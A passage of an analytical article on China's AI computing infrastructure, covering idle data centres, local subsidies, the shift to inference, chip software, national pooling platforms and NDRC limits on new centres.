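All of China's data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Guancha, an average of about 19 gigawatts. If everything planned in Ulanqab opened and ran at full load, that city's data centres would use nearly two-thirds as much. CAICT's high forecast for 2030 is more than 700 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 80 gigawatts. There may then be enough demand for Ulanqab's data centres, but only if demand grows that fast and other regions build less.

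After signing a contract, a developer has to put up the building, connect it to the grid, obtain the chips and find work for them. Delays at any stage reduce the power in use. The 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 was the capacity online, and Huxiu gives no figure for the power that customers used. Ulanqab still has better prospects than most western cities. Huxiu names DeepSeek, ByteDance, Huawei, Alibaba, Apple and Tencent among the companies drawn to it and to two other western hubs, Qingyang and Zhongwei. A company that builds for its own models already has a user for the centre, unlike a city that builds before finding customers.

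### Why chips stand idle

Huxiu, like other critics, blames low use of the centres on local targets for investment, racks and PFLOPS, which officials can meet without a single customer. Companies that use the centres care about card-hours, stability and the cost of a million tokens. There were 458 tenders for AI computing centres in China in 2024. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a centre for 1.5 billion yuan.

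Subsidies encourage building but do not fully explain it. Hunan province pays 10% of the equipment and software cost of a centre with more than 50 PFLOPS, up to 20 million yuan, which is not enough to make an empty centre profitable. Guancha suggests that a centre also adds assets to a state-owned company's balance sheet, helps the company get bank loans and policy funds, and gives the city something to show investors. But AI chips lose value faster than buildings, and many of the owners are local financing companies that already have heavy debts.

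Demand also changed while the centres were being built, which usually takes two or three years. In 2023 and 2024 local governments expected customers to train large models. Since then, many companies have found it cheaper to adapt an existing model or pay to use one. The market research firm IDC, cited by CAICT, forecast that inference, the running of trained models, would account for 72.6% of China's AI computing in 2025.

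The chips in a training centre can generally also run finished models, which is called inference, but selling inference is a different kind of business. CAICT found that centres usually charge for pre-training per server per month, and for inference per card-hour. One long training contract can fill a centre with little work from its staff. To sell inference, the operator has to serve many small customers, divide cards among them and respond quickly when demand changes. Many local centres were also too small for the training their operators hoped to attract. Pre-training a large general model takes a cluster of about 10,000 cards, while a centre of around 100 PFLOPS suits fine-tuning and inference.

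Distance from customers matters less than Chinese commentators suggest, at least for chatbots. Guo says data from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai. That is too slow by CAICT's standard for text chat, which is about 50 milliseconds, but it is only 8% of the 1.26 seconds that users already wait on average for the first token. The average wait grew by almost 500 milliseconds between 2025 and August 2026. If overloaded clusters caused even a quarter of that increase, an idle chip in the west could answer sooner than a busy one in Shanghai. Distance is a bigger problem for agents that call a model dozens of times in succession, and for cars and robots that have to react within milliseconds.

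Software is a better explanation. The state carrier China Telecom adapted DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model to an Ascend supernode in Guangdong and raised output per card to between 2.5 and 4.3 times its earlier level, according to CAICT. A customer who tested the system before this work would have concluded that Chinese cards were far too slow. Huawei's engineers and many outside developers support Ascend, but buyers of lesser-known chips may have to do most of this work themselves.

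The *Economic Daily* describes one unnamed computing project whose staff did not know the chips' basic software well, and where use stayed low for a long time. Use rose above 80% after engineers from the manufacturer moved in to tune the system. This suggests that at least some idle centres have potential customers nearby. Better software would not help other projects the newspaper describes, whose builders never identified any customers and discovered too late that local companies needed much less computing power than the projects provided.

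### Whether China has overcapacity

Guancha, a nationalist news site, calls Chinese overcapacity in computing "a false proposition" in response to a JPMorgan report, which cited an estimate that up to 80% of Chinese data centres might be idle. Guancha points out that this estimate combines old server halls, cloud facilities, supercomputing centres and AI centres. It also distinguishes five meanings of utilisation: whether racks are filled, servers are switched on, chips are busy, chips are doing useful training work, and customers are paying. In its view, China has too little high-quality computing power and cannot find enough use for the low-quality kind.

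This is a convincing answer to the 80% figure, and it fits Moonshot's experience. K3 needs groups of at least 64 closely linked chips with a lot of memory. A centre with a few hundred older cards from a little-known maker could not take over much of K3's traffic, even if all of them were free. Building more such centres would not have prevented the pause in subscriptions.

The idle centres are still wasteful, and they may have made the shortage worse. Making chips that no one uses takes up factory capacity and memory that could have gone to chips with customers. By Huxiu's figures, more than a dozen companies other than Huawei and Cambricon share about 46% of China's advanced chipmaking capacity. Some of them, such as Alibaba's chip business, have plenty of work for their chips. If the rest sell to idle centres, China gets less useful computing power from the same factories.

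### Moving work to idle centres

Guo estimates demand for advanced AI computing in 2026 at about 2,577 EFLOPS, nearly 400 more than China had in June. If 36.8% were the true rate of use nationwide, about 1,380 EFLOPS would be idle. The national computing network is attractive because using just over a quarter of that idle capacity would close the gap.

So far officials can monitor much more computing power than they can allocate. The state's monitoring platform covers about 70% of national AI capacity. CAICT describes a separate platform for finding and trading computing power, which had gathered a little over 100 EFLOPS by April 2026, or roughly 5% of national capacity. Guo reports that by October a system of linked platforms had connected 578 pools of computing power in all 31 provinces, including Ascend and Hygon chips. Customers do not necessarily use the pools that are connected.

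Local platforms have had modest results. CAICT reports that one in Wuxi pooled 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centres and served 17 companies, which spent a total of 24 million yuan. At the price per PFLOPS that the Guangxi government offered in its 2026 tender, that sum would rent only about 200 PFLOPS, or 6% of the pool. The centres may have sold additional capacity directly, since an operator that already has customers has little reason to use a platform.

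The easiest work to move to another centre is work that does not need an immediate answer, such as fine-tuning a small model, rendering a film, simulating a chemical reaction, generating video or processing a company's documents overnight. Each job fits inside one centre, and the customer can wait a few extra seconds. CAICT reports that a start-up with roots at a Hong Kong university trained its model in Guizhou, in the south-west, using capacity found by Shenzhen's platform. Inference can also run on a mixture of chips, because one request does not have to wait for another. A pool in Shandong, for instance, combines 304 newer and 720 older cards from Iluvatar CoreX.

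Combining different kinds of chips for a single training run is much harder. If 1,000 fast cards and 1,000 cards half as fast all process equal shares of the text, the fast cards finish early and wait, so the 2,000 cards together do only as much as the fast ones could alone. Software that gives the slower cards half as much text could raise the total to the equivalent of 1,500 fast cards. But the cards may also differ in memory, number formats and communication software, and each mismatch slows the run. Guo thinks Chinese chips need common technical standards to be combined efficiently.

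Carriers have had better results with joining distant sites:

| Trial | Set-up | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| China Unicom, Shanghai | Training across 300 kilometres | More than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster |
| China Mobile, Hebei | 70-billion-parameter model, 800-gigabit links | More than 98% |
| China Telecom and Huawei | Sites about 100 kilometres apart | Delay of 1.1 milliseconds |

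China Unicom's result is impressive because the links between its sites had less than one-sixteenth the capacity of the links within each site. In the third trial, the signal had to travel 100 kilometres, and light alone takes about a millisecond to cover that distance and return, so if the reported delay is for the round trip, the equipment added almost no delay.

However, these distances are short compared with the more than 1,000 kilometres between Inner Mongolia and Shanghai. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters would also require exchanging about 14 times as many corrections as training China Mobile's model. CAICT does not give the number of cards in these trials, and a few hundred would be a much easier test than tens of thousands. The carriers also ran the tests on their own networks and probably used matching chips. They have shown that a company can combine two of its own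 sites in the same region, but not that idle centres with different owners and different chips can be combined.

The *Economic Daily* reports that China also lacks a reliable way to measure work and settle payments between centres with different owners. If a customer in Shanghai runs a job in Gansu through a third company's platform, the customer, the centre and the platform have to agree on how many card-hours the job took and who pays if a chip fails halfway. The newspaper proposes short rentals, prices that vary by time of day, and vouchers that subsidise users instead of builders. Hubei handed out 50 million yuan of such vouchers in 2025, covering 10% of users' costs. How people spend the vouchers shows which centres they want to use, but a 10% discount probably won't persuade a company to rewrite its software for an unfamiliar chip.

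### Limits on new centres

In October 2025 the NDRC, the state planning agency, told local governments that in principle they could not build new large or very large data centres outside the national hubs. Huxiu's July article reports that the agency also encouraged the owners of small, scattered and inefficient centres to consolidate.

The rule restricts where new centres are built but doesn't require them to have customers. More than 80% of AI capacity is already in the hubs, several of which are in the west, where use is low. The *Economic Daily* calls for a stricter test that would require a project to have a list of intended uses and signed agreements to buy its computing power before it is approved. That would prevent some centres from being built and left unused, but it would also favour the carriers and large technology companies, which can promise to use a centre themselves.

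Construction has not slowed much. According to Huxiu, about 500 centres were in operation in June 2026 and nearly 400 more were under construction or planned. They include a project in Shandong, which is not one of the eight national hubs. A city-owned company in Jinan, the provincial capital, announced plans in July for a computing network on the scale of 100,000 cards.
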